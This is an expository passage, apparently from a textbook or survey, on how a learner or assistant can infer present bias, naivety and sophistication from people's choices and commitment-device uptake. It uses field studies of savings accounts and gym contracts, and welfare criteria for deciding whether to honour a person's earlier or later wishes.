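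Optimism is harder to separate from naivety, because an optimist also plans more work than she ends up doing. Gibson and colleagues distinguish the two by telling people what they chose in the past. Someone who had underestimated the work should then plan less of it. Someone who is only present-biased might change her prediction of what she will do, but she has no reason to change her plan, because the advance choice in the formulas above does not depend on $\hat\beta$. The results ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistency and were consistent with optimism.

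Doubt about whether a delayed reward will be paid matters less when the pay comes later whatever she chooses. If she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the experimenter will pay, she asks for 36 tasks in advance and does 32.4 on the day, so the ratio of tasks done to tasks requested is still 0.90. Doubt is a problem in choices such as 50 dollars now or 55 in four weeks, because it affects only one of the options.

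A preference for certainty can look like a preference for the present. Reddinger describes an experiment by Keren and Roelofsma that used imaginary money. In it, 82 percent of people preferred 50 dollars now to 55 in four weeks, but only 37 percent preferred the smaller sum when both payments were 26 weeks further away. When each payment had a 50 percent chance of being paid, those shares were 39 and 33 percent, so making the immediate payment uncertain removed most of the reversal.

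Reddinger had people divide 360 counting tasks between two Wednesdays, first on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday. In one group, each choice had a 10 percent chance of being carried out, and the estimate of $\beta$ was 1.01. In another group, people knew on the first Wednesday that the choice they were about to make would be carried out, and the estimate was 0.58.

This is a problem for the usual practice of drawing one choice at random. In the experiment with the Berkeley students, each choice in week 2 had only a 9 percent chance of counting. The students still showed present bias, but the low chance may have weakened it. Most everyday temptations are immediate and certain, so people may resist them less well than an estimate of 0.89 suggests.

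Measurements of one person can also vary from month to month. Augenblick and colleagues repeated their procedure in weeks 4 and 5. Students who had shifted work to the later date the first time had about a 35 percent chance of doing so the second time, compared with about 22 percent for students who had not. The difference is statistically significant but too small to justify labeling someone present-biased after one pair of choices. The amounts that students shifted on the two occasions were not significantly correlated. Wiegand (2026), in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, measured the same people repeatedly over several weeks and also found that their discounting changed. A learner would do better to repeat the comparison and allow $\beta$ to vary than to treat the first estimate as a fixed trait.

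### Choosing the next question

Repeated questions take up people's time, so it helps to choose each one in the light of the answers so far. Bayesian experimental design does this by calculating the expected information gain, which is how much an answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty on average. If $\theta$ is what the learner wants to know, $\xi$ a possible question and $y$ the answer, the gain is

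$$\text{EIG}(\xi) = H[p(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[p(\theta \mid \xi, y)]\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the learner's probabilities are.

Suppose a learner thinks $\beta$ is equally likely to be any of the eight values 0.3, 0.4, ..., 1.0. It can ask whether someone would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work today or more hours in two weeks. If the alternative is eight hours, only people with a $\beta$ of 0.9 or 1.0 would work today, and the expected information gain is 0.81 bits. If the alternative is eleven hours, people with any of the top four values would work today, and the expected gain is one bit. If people answered without error, the learner could identify $\beta$ with three questions by choosing each one in light of the earlier answers. If it had to fix the questions in advance, it would need seven to be sure of identifying $\beta$.

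Choosing only the best next question can still be short-sighted. In the first example, an advance choice by itself gives no information about $\beta$, so a learner trying to learn only $\beta$ would have no reason to ask for it. Yet if the learner doesn't know how burdensome the tasks are, it needs the advance choice to interpret the choice on the day.

Researchers plan whole sequences of questions by training a neural network on simulated people before the experiment begins. Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) also retrain the network during the experiment, using the person's answers so far. They report that their method, *Step-DAD*, consistently chose better questions than the best existing methods and worked better when answers differed from those in its training. It also needed much less computation than working out the best next question from scratch each time.

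These gains depend on the model of the person. Hedman and colleagues warn that a network trained only in advance relies on the model twice, to simulate the answers and to judge how informative they are, so errors in the model do more damage. Retraining helps, but it keeps the same set of candidates. A learner that considered only exponential discounters would expect the same answer a week ahead and on the day, apart from noise, and would have little reason to ask both times. In addition, if impatient answers lead to better offers, someone who notices this has an incentive to exaggerate her impatience.

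## Self-imposed restrictions as evidence

The offer to fix the split of the remaining cake distinguished the three people because only the sophisticated one would pay for it. A learner can treat the purchase of any restriction as the same kind of evidence. Abbring and colleagues note that researchers have taken demand for commitment as a sign of sophisticated present bias, but Abbring and colleagues knew of no one who had formally used it to identify discounting in models like theirs. A purchase is weaker evidence the more often people buy restrictions for other reasons, including by mistake.

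Suppose a gym has four equally common types of customer, with the same costs and discounting as in the earlier gym example. Three types get a benefit of 30 from exercise. Of these, one is time-consistent and doesn't discount, one is naive and one is sophisticated. The fourth type is also time-consistent, but her benefit is only 10, which is less than the effort. Each customer departs from the response expected of her type 5 percent of the time.

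The gym first offers a plain membership. The first two types should buy it, and the last two should stay home. If a customer stays home, the learner assigns each of the last two types a probability of 0.475. It can't tell them apart, although one would welcome help with exercising and the other would rather be left alone.

The gym then offers her a lock-in for an extra 0.5. The locked-in plan is worth 1 to the sophisticated customer, so she should accept. The naive customer and the first of the time-consistent customers expect to exercise without it, and the fourth customer doesn't want to exercise, so none of them has a reason to accept. The last two columns show what the learner believes after the customer accepts.

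| Customer | After she stays home | After she accepts, 5% errors | After she accepts, 30% errors on the lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent, benefit 30 | 0.025 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| Naive, benefit 30 | 0.025 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| Sophisticated, benefit 30 | 0.475 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Time-consistent, benefit 10 | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

If people rarely make errors when offered a lock-in, the learner can be nearly certain about a person after seeing her buy it once. If 30 percent of responses are errors, the learner still has almost a one in three chance of being wrong about her, and if half are errors, her acceptance provides no evidence. The learner therefore needs a realistic estimate of the error rate.

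### A savings account that locks

The best-known field evidence comes from a rural bank in the Philippines. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and randomly chose 710 of them to be offered an account with restricted withdrawals. Clients picked a date or a savings target and could not withdraw their money until they reached it, except in an emergency. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, so a time-consistent client had no obvious reason to want it. Of those offered the account, 202 (28 percent) opened one.

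The survey had asked respondents whether they would prefer 200 pesos now or 300 in a month, and 200 pesos in six months or 300 in seven. Women who chose the 200 pesos only when they could have it immediately were 15.8 percentage points more likely than other women to open the account. This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 8.5 points. For men, the difference was 4.6 points and not statistically significant.

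On these figures, opening an account is only weak evidence that a woman gave such reversed answers. About 29 percent of the women gave them, and 31 percent of the women who received the offer accepted it. If the 15.8-point figure is right, a rough calculation puts the probability that a woman gave reversed answers at about 40 percent if she opened an account and 24 percent if she declined. The true connection may be stronger, because survey answers are noisy. About 20 percent of clients reversed in the opposite direction, which Ashraf and colleagues attribute mostly to noise. But the questions that predicted take-up were about money, and the last section gave reasons to distrust those. Similar questions about rice and ice cream did not predict take-up.

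The offer also seems to have increased saving. After a year, the balances of clients who received it had grown by 411 pesos (about 8 dollars) more than those of the control group. This difference was roughly 80 percent of the average starting balance. A third group had the same sales visit and encouragement to set a goal, but no offer of the account. Compared with that group, the average gain was not statistically significant, although clients with the offer were 5.6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings.

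Clients' behavior after opening the account is also informative. A year later, half the accounts still held only the minimum opening deposit of 100 pesos, so for many people the restriction covered very little money. But 110 accounts had reached their chosen date by then, and in 109 of them the client renewed the restriction instead of withdrawing the money. Someone who had opened the account by mistake could easily have withdrawn the money at that point, though some of the renewals could be due to inertia.

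### Contracts to exercise more and to exercise less

One way to estimate the error rate is to also offer people the opposite restriction. Carrera, Royer and colleagues did this in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2021) with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members chose between 80 dollars for certain and 80 dollars only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more than the first, so it should appeal only to someone who wants the threat of losing the money. Members also chose between 80 dollars for certain and 80 dollars only if they went 11 times or fewer. Many also made both choices with thresholds of 8 and 16 visits.

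| Threshold | Took the contract for more visits | Took the contract for fewer visits | Took "fewer", among those who took "more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 visits | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 visits | 32% | 27% | 43% |

The last two columns weaken what would otherwise look like strong evidence that gym members know they are present-biased. Nearly half of those who took the contract to make at least 12 visits also took the contract to make at most 11, and nobody can want to commit herself to both. Some members might sincerely want to exercise less, perhaps because they use the gym to avoid other work, but that wouldn't explain why they took both contracts.

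Members who took one contract were also more likely to take the other. If members had known which way they wanted to change their behavior, taking one should have made them less likely to take the other. If everyone had been equally prone to random errors, it should have made no difference. Carrera and colleagues conclude that members misjudged what these contracts were worth to them and that some misjudged more than others. They add that some people may like to accept offers, feel pressure to accept, or assume that anything researchers offer must be valuable.

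If every contract for fewer visits was a mistake, the error rate was around 30 percent, as in the last column of the four-customer table. Errors weaken the evidence most when few people want the restriction. In an example from Carrera and colleagues, 5 percent of people want a contract and 10 percent of choices are mistakes, so 14 percent choose the contract, and fewer than a third of them want it.

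The members did show some awareness of their bias when Carrera and colleagues measured it another way. They asked members how often they would go if they earned between 1 and 12 dollars a visit, and how much each of these schemes was worth to them. Someone who expects to go eight times and cares only about the money should value an extra dollar per visit at about 8 dollars. If she values it at more, she is also willing to pay for the additional visits she expects it to cause. On average, members were willing to pay 1.78 dollars to get themselves to go once more. Errors in both directions cancel out in an average like this, but not in yes-or-no choices, because someone who doesn't want a contract can only err by taking it.

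Members who scored one standard deviation higher on this measure were only about 3 percentage points more likely to take the contracts for more visits. Members who overestimated their attendance were more likely to take the contracts than those who forecast it accurately, so take-up was partly a sign of naivety.

Carrera and colleagues also showed some members a graph of their own past visits and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. This information lowered members' forecasts and led them to place a higher value on incentives to exercise, as one would expect if they had become more sophisticated. But it also reduced take-up of the contracts by 8 percentage points, from 52 percent in the group that did not receive it. Presumably some members now realised that they would miss the target and lose the 80 dollars.

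Members who took the 12-visit contract were much like everyone else, which is the most discouraging result for a learner. Carrera and colleagues used forecasts, valuations and visits to estimate an average $\beta$ of 0.55 and an average $\hat\beta$ of 0.84. Among members who took the contract, the averages were 0.50 and 0.81. Learning that someone took the contract should therefore hardly change an estimate of either number.

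Whether the contract worked doesn't show why a member chose it. Carrera and colleagues assigned the 12-visit contract to some members at random, whether or not they had wanted it. It added 3.5 visits for those who had chosen it and 4.0 for those who had not. The threat to withhold 80 dollars evidently makes people go to the gym more, whatever their reason for accepting the contract. Of the members who had chosen it, 35 percent still missed the target.

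Carrera and colleagues tested whether these members misread the questions or did not care, and found little sign of either. Members who expected to make many visits thought they were more likely to meet the targets for more visits and less likely to stay within the limits, so they understood the difference. Take-up of the contracts for fewer visits fell only from 31 to 30 percent when the researchers left out everyone who failed a check on attention or understanding. These contracts also did not attract only people who would have stayed under the limit anyway, since members who expected to exceed it by two or four visits took them nearly as often.

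A better reply is that the error rate may be lower elsewhere. The 80 dollars came from the researchers, so a member who took the wrong contract lost only money she had just received. Among the studies with penalties in Carrera and colleagues' list of 33 commitment studies, average take-up was 47 percent when the researchers supplied the money and 22 percent when people risked their own. Carrera and colleagues accept that larger stakes might make people choose more carefully, that other contracts might suit people better, and that their results come from one gym. A learner should not assume a 30 percent error rate everywhere, though it has no good reason to assume a rate as low as 5 percent.

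### Getting more out of an acceptance

Experience seems to reduce these errors. In *Self-Control at Work* (2015), Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan offered data-entry workers contracts that cost them money if they missed a target, and 36 percent accepted. Carrera and colleagues report that acceptance was related to signs of time inconsistency only after the workers had faced the choice repeatedly. The workers' early decisions seem to have included a good deal of error. This is a reason to make the offer more than once and give more weight to the later answers.

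How much a second offer helps depends on where the errors come from. In the example of the customer who stayed home, suppose that 30 percent of responses to lock-in offers are errors. These could be independent slips that everyone is equally likely to make. Or five in nine customers could answer such offers at random while the rest err 5 percent of the time, which also averages 30 percent. Either way, the learner can repeat the offer or add an opposite one, a contract that charges her 0.5 and keeps her away from the gym, which none of the four customers should want. The table gives the probability that she is sophisticated.

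| Her answers | Everyone errs equally | Some answer at random |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the lock-in | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Accepts it on two occasions | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Accepts it, refuses the opposite | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Accepts both | 0.68 | 0.51 |

If everyone is equally error-prone, the learner can infer nothing from a person's answer to the opposite offer. If some people answer at random, a person who accepts both offers may be one of them, and the learner should largely ignore her answers. The gym members look more like the second case, because those who took one contract were more likely to take the other.

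If a person also accepts the opposite contract, that casts doubt on whether she took the first one to change her behaviour, but refusing it is weaker evidence that she did. Carrera and colleagues looked at gym members who took a contract for more visits and refused one for fewer, and still found no connection between these choices and how much the members valued changing their own behaviour.

Charging for the restriction can also help. In the transcription experiment of the last section, 59 percent of the students accepted a free commitment, although their choices about effort identified only 33 percent as present-biased. Indifferent people may accept a free restriction because it has no downside if they expect it never to constrain them. Demand fell substantially once there was a small price. Charging did not always have this effect. In Frank Schilbach's experiment in India, people chose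 between money for certain and the same amount only if they stayed sober, and between 31 and 55 percent chose the second. Carrera and colleagues report less evidence in this experiment that people accepted the restriction because it had no downside for them.

### Commitments that fail

A person who accepts a restriction and then breaks it gives the learner more evidence about their preferences. In a second Philippine experiment, John offered low-income clients an account that required regular instalments and let them choose the penalty for missing them. Take-up was 27 percent, compared with 42 percent for an account with withdrawal restrictions. Offering the instalment account raised average savings considerably, but 55 percent of those who took it up defaulted.

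John suggests that these clients set penalties too low to overcome their temptation. The partially naive gym member who agreed to a fee of 0.5 and then went home made the same mistake. People whose survey answers indicated sophisticated present bias were less likely to take up the contract and less likely to default, which supports this explanation. Taking the contract was therefore evidence against full sophistication, the opposite of what the four-customer calculation would imply.

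A learner with the right background knowledge can use a broken commitment to bound both $\beta$ and $\hat\beta$. Suppose the learner knows that the gym member's effort is 16, that her later benefit is 30 and that $\delta = 1$. At the gym, exercising is worth $30\beta - 16$ to her, and leaving costs the fee of 0.5. She signed up because she expected the fee to make her exercise, so $\hat\beta$ must be at least 15.5/30, or about 0.517. She would not have wanted the fee if she had expected to exercise without it, so $\hat\beta$ must be below 16/30, or about 0.533. Since she left anyway, her actual $\beta$ is below 0.517, which means she overestimated it when she signed up.

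Illness that day could also explain the same record. Similarly, someone who saves in instalments may default because she lost income, not because she spent it. A learner would need data on several defaults, or some information about what happened in between, before inferring that she misjudged herself.

### Choosing a shorter menu

In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, a diner's ranking of three menus shows whether she expects to resist a burger or give in to it. If she ranks a menu with only salad above one with both salad and a burger, and ranks that menu above one with only a burger, she expects to resist with some effort. If she ranks the salad-only menu first but is indifferent between the other two, she expects to give in. Paying for the salad-only menu is consistent with either expectation.

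In a 2018 laboratory experiment, Séverine Toussaert used menu choices to measure temptation and self-control. Carrera and colleagues list 45 percent of her participants as choosing to have an option removed. That figure alone does not show how many expected to give in. Ranking all three menus takes participants longer, and each extra comparison is another chance for error.

Field evidence doesn't show that the people who give in are the ones who ask for shorter menus. After the grocery customers in the last section had made their exchanges, the researchers offered to remove the chance to exchange next time. About a third accepted, and customers who had been inconsistent were less likely to accept. Some of the inconsistent customers were presumably naive and saw no need for the restriction. Others may have been glad of the exchange and had no reason to give it up.

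### Why a refusal reveals less

In the four-customer calculation, refusing the lock-in is as informative as accepting it. If the customer stays home and then refuses, the probability that she is sophisticated falls from 0.475 to about 0.05. But this happens only because the calculation assumes that every sophisticated customer wants the lock-in.

Earlier, a chance $q$ of illness reduced the value of the locked-in plan to $1 - 15q$. At a price of 0.5, a sophisticated customer should refuse the plan if her chance of illness is above one in thirty. Suppose half of sophisticated customers are above that threshold. With a 5 percent error rate, a refusal now lowers the probability that a customer is sophisticated only to 0.32, while an acceptance still raises it to 0.90. This is because the need for flexibility gives sophisticated customers a reason to refuse but gives no one else a reason to accept.

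Real life may be uncertain enough for this reason to dominate. In *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?* (2015), Laibson argued from numerical examples that theory predicts little demand for commitment. Carrera and colleagues prove more general versions of his argument. In one of their examples, the cost of a visit is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the cost exceeds the later benefit at least a fifth of the time, nobody with a $\hat\beta$ of 0.8 or more wants any commitment.

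To see why, suppose the benefit and $\hat\beta$ are both 0.8. She expects to go whenever the cost is below 0.64. A contract that made her go every time would add the visits that cost between 0.64 and 0.8, which she wants in advance, for an average gain of 0.0128. But it would also add the visits that cost more than 0.8, for an average loss of 0.02. So she should refuse the contract even if it is free, although she is present-biased and knows it. A penalty too small to make her go every time would not help, because she would sometimes pay it.

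This makes the high take-up in experiments more suspicious. If sophisticated people would mostly refuse such contracts, many who accept them are probably making a mistake. Someone who expects strong temptation also expects to pay the penalty more often, which could explain why the gym members took fewer contracts once they knew themselves better.

Naive people refuse to restrict their options because they expect to carry out their plans anyway. If a customer buys the plain membership, the learner assigns a probability of 0.475 to her being naive and the same to her being time-consistent. Both types should refuse a lock-in, so offering one wouldn't help the learner tell them apart. The learner would do better to wait and see whether she exercises.

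A customer may also refuse a lock-in because of its price. A sophisticated customer who declines one at 1.5 may still want it at 0.5, so a refusal only puts an upper limit on how much she values the restriction. The learner can lower the price until she accepts, but a price of zero will also attract people who are indifferent.

### Changing one's mind without wanting to be bound

A person who reverses her choices and refuses every restriction may have no self-control problem. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) describes someone who cares about the future as much as the present but can't see it clearly. She judges a future reward by imagining it, and her impression is right on average but gets noisier the further away the reward is.

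A sensible person gives less weight to a noisier impression and relies more on what such rewards are usually like. If rewards of this kind have an average value of $\mu$ and her impression is $s$, her best estimate at a delay of $t$ is

$$\mu + D(t)\,(s - \mu), \qquad D(t) = \frac{1}{1+\alpha t}.$$

This holds when the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay. Here $\alpha$ is the variance that each period adds, divided by the variance of rewards of this kind. It is unrelated to the noise parameter in earlier sections. When $\mu$ is zero, her average estimate is the true value multiplied by $D(t)$, which is the hyperbolic discount function.

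Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and she can have a reward worth 10 on one day or a reward worth 15 a day later. Ten days before the first reward, her estimates of the two average 10/11 and 15/12, or 0.91 and 1.25, so she plans to wait. On the day of the first reward, she sees that it is worth 10, while her average estimate of the second is 7.5, so she takes the first.

Someone who expects to know more on the day than she does now wouldn't pay to bind herself to her earlier plan. An observer who knew the values of both options would say that she chose badly, but she would see a lock-in as making her act on worse information. Gabaix and Laibson point out that she behaves just like a naive hyperbolic discounter, so a learner can't distinguish the two from preference reversals and a lack of interest in commitment.

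The difference matters to an adviser, since this person needs a better picture of the later reward and might get little from a restriction. Gabaix and Laibson predict that such people will look more patient when they have more experience with the choice, more time to think, or less on their mind. They cite experiments with monkeys, which seemed to discount rewards by 10 percent per second in an abstract computer task but showed very little discounting in a similar foraging task. A learner could test for unclear foresight by describing the later reward more vividly and seeing whether the reversals become rarer. If they become only somewhat rarer, both explanations may be partly right, and Gabaix and Laibson do not claim that unclear foresight replaces ordinary present bias.

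*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* applies a similar distinction to people who say they value privacy but give their data away. In an online field experiment, Cofone (2026) put prices on precommitment and on flexibility in decisions about disclosing information, and people preferred flexibility. Cofone concludes that they are uncertain what companies will do with their data, and that temptation is not the main cause of their disclosures. The preference for flexibility is good evidence that people expect to learn something relevant later. It is weaker evidence against temptation, because people who are naive about their own temptation would not pay for precommitment either, and someone can be both uncertain and tempted.

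### Restrictions aimed at other people

Some people restrict their own options because of what others might do. A woman who can't withdraw her savings can't hand them over to a husband or cousin who asks for them. Ashraf and colleagues cite Anderson and Baland, who found that married women were much more likely to join informal savings clubs, apparently to keep money from their husbands. At the Philippine bank, single women were if anything more likely than married women to open the locked account. This is evidence against hiding money from husbands as the motive there, but most single women in the area live with relatives and may have wanted to protect their savings from them. The account also labeled the money for a purpose, such as school fees or Christmas, which might have helped some clients even without the lock.

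Other researchers have considered peer pressure and the wish to make a good impression. Exley and Naecker found that people wanted commitment more when others could observe their choice. Someone who publicly promises to give up smoking may do so to win respect, whether or not she expects to be tempted. Of the 33 studies that Carrera and colleagues list, only 17 mention social motives like these or confusion as possible explanations, and eight discuss one in depth as a likely reason why people choose commitment.

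A restriction can also be a bargaining move. A seller who would accept 80 for a car might arrange to lose 30 if she sells it for less than 100, and tell the buyer. She does this to convince the buyer that she can't afford to accept less than 100, not because she expects her own preferences to change. The arrangement is useless if the buyer doesn't know about it.

A learner can often separate these motives by changing who knows about the restriction or whom it stops. A secret restriction is no use to someone who wants to impress others or win a negotiation, but it is useful to someone who expects to be tempted. For savings, the learner could offer a client two accounts. The first is hidden from her relatives, but she can empty it at any time. Her relatives know about the second, but nobody can open it before December. A client who worries that she will be tempted to spend the money should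 prefer the second account. The first would suit a client who worries about requests from her family, although she might also like the second because she could truthfully say that she can't get at the money.

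## Deciding which of the person's conflicting wishes to serve

Suppose a learner has correctly inferred that the gym member is naive, with $\beta = 1/2$ and $\delta = 1$, and that her rewards are −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising and 30 for the later benefit. Its model predicts every choice she makes. An assistant using this model still has to decide whether to encourage her to exercise, because she wants to exercise when she signs up but wants to go home once she is at the gym.

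| Outcome | Value when she signs up | Value at the gym | Value without present bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys and exercises | 6 | −1 | 13 |
| Buys and goes home | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Never buys | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(At the gym she has already paid the fee, so it doesn't count in that column.)

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, present both sides of this dispute. Some people would trust the person's earlier choice, because she made it at a distance from whatever weakens her self-control. Others would trust her later choice, because they think people fully appreciate a reward only in the moment and consider it too abstractly beforehand. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that patterns of choice cannot settle the dispute. More data would not help, since both sides can agree on every prediction and still disagree about what is good for her.

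### What each standard recommends

Many economists who use the quasi-hyperbolic model judge welfare by the long-run criterion, which sets $\beta$ to 1 and keeps $\delta$. By this standard she should exercise, since that is worth 13. The main argument for this criterion is that she uses the same weights herself when she compares options whose costs and benefits are all in the future.

The long-run criterion can conflict with her wishes at sign-up as well as at the gym. If the membership cost 10 instead of 1, the full plan would be worth $-10 + \tfrac12(30-16) = -3$ to her when she signs up, but 4 by the long-run criterion. An assistant that followed the criterion would press her to buy a membership she doesn't want and then to use it when she would rather go home. She would agree to the plan only if someone asked her earlier, when the fee was also in the future.

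A more cautious standard, which economists call the multi-self Pareto criterion, treats her as a series of selves and calls one outcome better than another only if at least one self prefers it and none objects. The self at the gym objects to exercising, so this standard does not rank exercising against going home. It does rank never paying the fee above paying it and going home, because the wasted fee hurts the self who pays and helps no other. Bernheim and Rangel point out that the criterion can be too permissive even without present bias. Saving a whole cake for the last day passes the test, because any other division would leave the last day's self with less.

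Bernheim and Rangel's own standard relies only on choices. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. The gym member goes home when she could exercise, but would choose exercise if she could commit at sign-up, so this standard doesn't rank the two either. Taken literally, it doesn't even rank a wasted membership below none, because the naive member ended up with one when she could have stayed away. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to avoid that conclusion by leaving out choices the member made while confused or misled, but the analyst then has to defend which choices to leave out.

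For quasi-hyperbolic people who foresee their own behaviour, Bernheim and Rangel prove a simple test. Let $u_t$ be the utility in period $t$, with zero as the lowest possible level, and define

$$U = u_1 + \beta\sum_{t>1}\delta^{t-1}u_t, \qquad W = \sum_{t\ge1}(\beta\delta)^{t-1}u_t.$$

$U$ is how she values an option in period one. $W$ applies her present bias again at every step. If they consider all possible choices, option $x$ is unambiguously better than option $y$ exactly when $W(x) > U(y)$. For the coupon example with $\beta = 1/2$ and $\delta = 1$, the values are:

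| Film | U | W |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, worth 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Week 2, worth 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Week 3, worth 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Week 4, worth 13 | 6.5 | 1.6 |

The choice-based standard gives only one ranking, which puts the week 1 film above the week 2 film. It does not rank the last film above the first, because a sophisticated person chooses the first, even though all her selves would prefer the last. Unlike the choice-based standard, the multi-self criterion therefore supports committing to the last film over the first.

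The choice-based standard can even fail to rank a large reward above a small one on the same day. Suppose the same person can choose 10 or 6 in period three, but if she chooses the 10, she will have a chance to take 5.1 in period two instead. She knows she would take it, since the 10 would then count as only 5. In period one, the 5.1 is worth 2.55 to her and the 6 is worth 3, so she commits to the 6. The problem gets worse over longer periods. With $\beta = 0.95$ and daily periods, one reward thirty days away has to be more than four times as large as another on the same day before the standard ranks it higher. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their test may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement saving, and they look for good reasons to exclude some choices. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, a later paper by Bernheim, says that he no longer agrees with everything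 in this earlier work.

The assistant could instead defer to what she wants at the moment, which is roughly what a platform does when it maximises engagement. The argument for deferring is that she is a competent adult and she is the one who has to make the effort. But an assistant that always deferred could not help her keep a commitment, because it would release her whenever the commitment became inconvenient.

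### Is there a rational self to recover?

The long-run criterion is easier to defend if present bias is a mistake, because the assistant is then helping her to get what she really wants. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise this kind of "preference purification", which means working out what someone would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control, and treating the result as her real preference. They argue that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nothing known in psychology supports this view.

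Infante and colleagues' main example is Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit from a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but reasons without error and has perfect self-control. He knows everything about how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He may still be unable to tell which is worth more, and he still feels drawn to whichever is at the front. They argue that following this inclination breaks no rule of reasoning. The SuperReasoner's choices could then depend on the display just as Joe's do, and there would be no hidden preference for a planner to find.

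They make a similar objection to a method for medical decisions that estimates how a patient distorts probabilities and then replaces the distorted values with correct ones. The estimates show that the patient chooses as if she had the probabilities wrong, but she may know them perfectly well. Setting $\beta$ to 1 is open to the same objection. The gym member acts as if she halved the value of later rewards, but that doesn't prove that she first valued them correctly and then made an error. Perfect self-control would help her act on the judgement that exercise is worth the effort, but it would not show that this judgement is right and her reluctance at the gym is wrong.

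The critique is less persuasive when applied to some people. Infante and colleagues accept that a model with a far-sighted and an impulsive system may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails. A gym member who regrets every missed session is more like that drug user than like Joe, who has no view about where the cake should be.

Thoma (2020) calls the critique powerful, but others have defended a form of purification that does not assume an inner agent. The philosopher Daniel Hausman treats preferences as evidence about well-being, and thinks they are weaker evidence when a person is short-sighted or weak-willed. In their reply to him, *On the Econ within* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. On Hausman's view, an assistant needs to know whether the member's choice at sign-up or her choice at the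 gym is the better guide to how her life will go, not what her rational self wants. Facts about her health and mood would help the assistant judge which choice is the better guide.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* bases its defence on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she reasons. The member's attitudes conflict if she believes that exercising is best all things considered but goes home anyway. She could remove the conflict by exercising or by giving up the belief, so coherence alone does not seem enough for an assistant to decide which to encourage.

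If she approves of a choice afterwards, that may not show that the assistant served the right wish. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through interaction, including with AI systems, and cites evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it. If an assistant gets her to exercise for a year and she is glad of it, the year may have changed what she values, and she might have been equally content with a year of evenings at home.

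Infante and colleagues do not object to a professional who resolves inconsistencies in a client's preferences because she has to make a decision, as long as she doesn't claim to have discovered what the client truly wants. An assistant could likewise adopt the long-run criterion without claiming that it reveals what the person truly wants. The assistant would then need another reason to override what the person wants now, and the obvious one is that the person asked it to.

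### When someone asks to be released

A student asks her assistant to block a video site on weekday evenings. One evening she asks it to lift the block. Her circumstances may have changed, or she may just be tempted.

Suppose that refusing costs her 10 if her circumstances have changed, and releasing her costs 2 if they have not. The other two combinations cost nothing. If $p$ is the probability of a real change, refusing has an expected cost of $10p$ and releasing has an expected cost of $2(1-p)$. The assistant should release her when

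$$10p > 2(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > \tfrac16.$$

In general, the threshold is the loss from a wrong release divided by the sum of the losses from a wrong release and a wrong refusal. It is low here because the loss from a wrong refusal is five times as large as the loss from a wrong release.

These losses depend on whose valuation the assistant uses. Suppose an evening of videos is worth 8 to her that evening, but she loses 10 the next day because of unfinished work, which gives the net loss of 2. The real change is that she needs a recorded lecture on the site for an assignment due the next day, and she would lose 10 that day if she missed it. If she gets access for this reason, she watches only the lecture.

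| Whose valuation | Cost of a wrong refusal | Cost of a wrong release | Release if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hers without present bias | 10 | 2 | 1/6 |
| Hers that evening, β = 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 1/10 |
| Hers that evening, β = 0.5 | 5 | −3 | 0 |
| A tutor's, who cares only about her work | 10 | 10 | 1/2 |

When she set up the block, everything was in the future, so her present bias reduced both costs by the same factor and the threshold was also 1/6. That evening, with $\beta = 0.5$, the videos are worth 8 and the unfinished work counts as only 5. By that valuation, a "wrong" release is a gain of 3, so the assistant should always let her in. The tutor gives no weight to her enjoyment and would keep the site blocked unless a real change was more likely than not. An assistant that knew how present-biased the student was could predict her behaviour perfectly and still not know whether to use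 her valuation that evening, her valuation without present bias or the tutor's.

The assistant also has to estimate $p$, and the request is only weak evidence of a real change, especially if temptation often makes her ask. Suppose her circumstances change on 5 percent of evenings and she always asks for release when they do. If temptation makes her ask on 30 percent of the other evenings, the probability of a real change given a request is about 15 percent, just below 1/6. If temptation makes her ask on only 20 percent of them, the probability is about 21 percent, and the assistant should release her.

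A reason is useful evidence if she can't easily make it up. If she forwards a message from her lecturer, and could have produced something similar on only one in ten of the evenings when she was merely tempted, the probability rises to about 64 percent. But if the assistant accepts any plausible story, she will presumably learn to tell one whenever she is tempted, and the probability falls back to 15 percent.

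Offering to unblock the site in an hour can separate the two cases better than an argument about reasons. If an hour away already counts as the future for her, she now discounts the videos as well as the unfinished work, and she values the evening at $\tfrac12(8-10) = -1$. If she is only tempted, she should turn the offer down. If she needs the lecture, she will accept and lose an hour. Suppose she values that hour at 1. The expected loss from the delay is then $p$, which is always less than the expected loss from refusing, and the assistant should unblock the site immediately only if $p$ is above 2/3. An hour would be too short for someone whose temptation lasts all evening.

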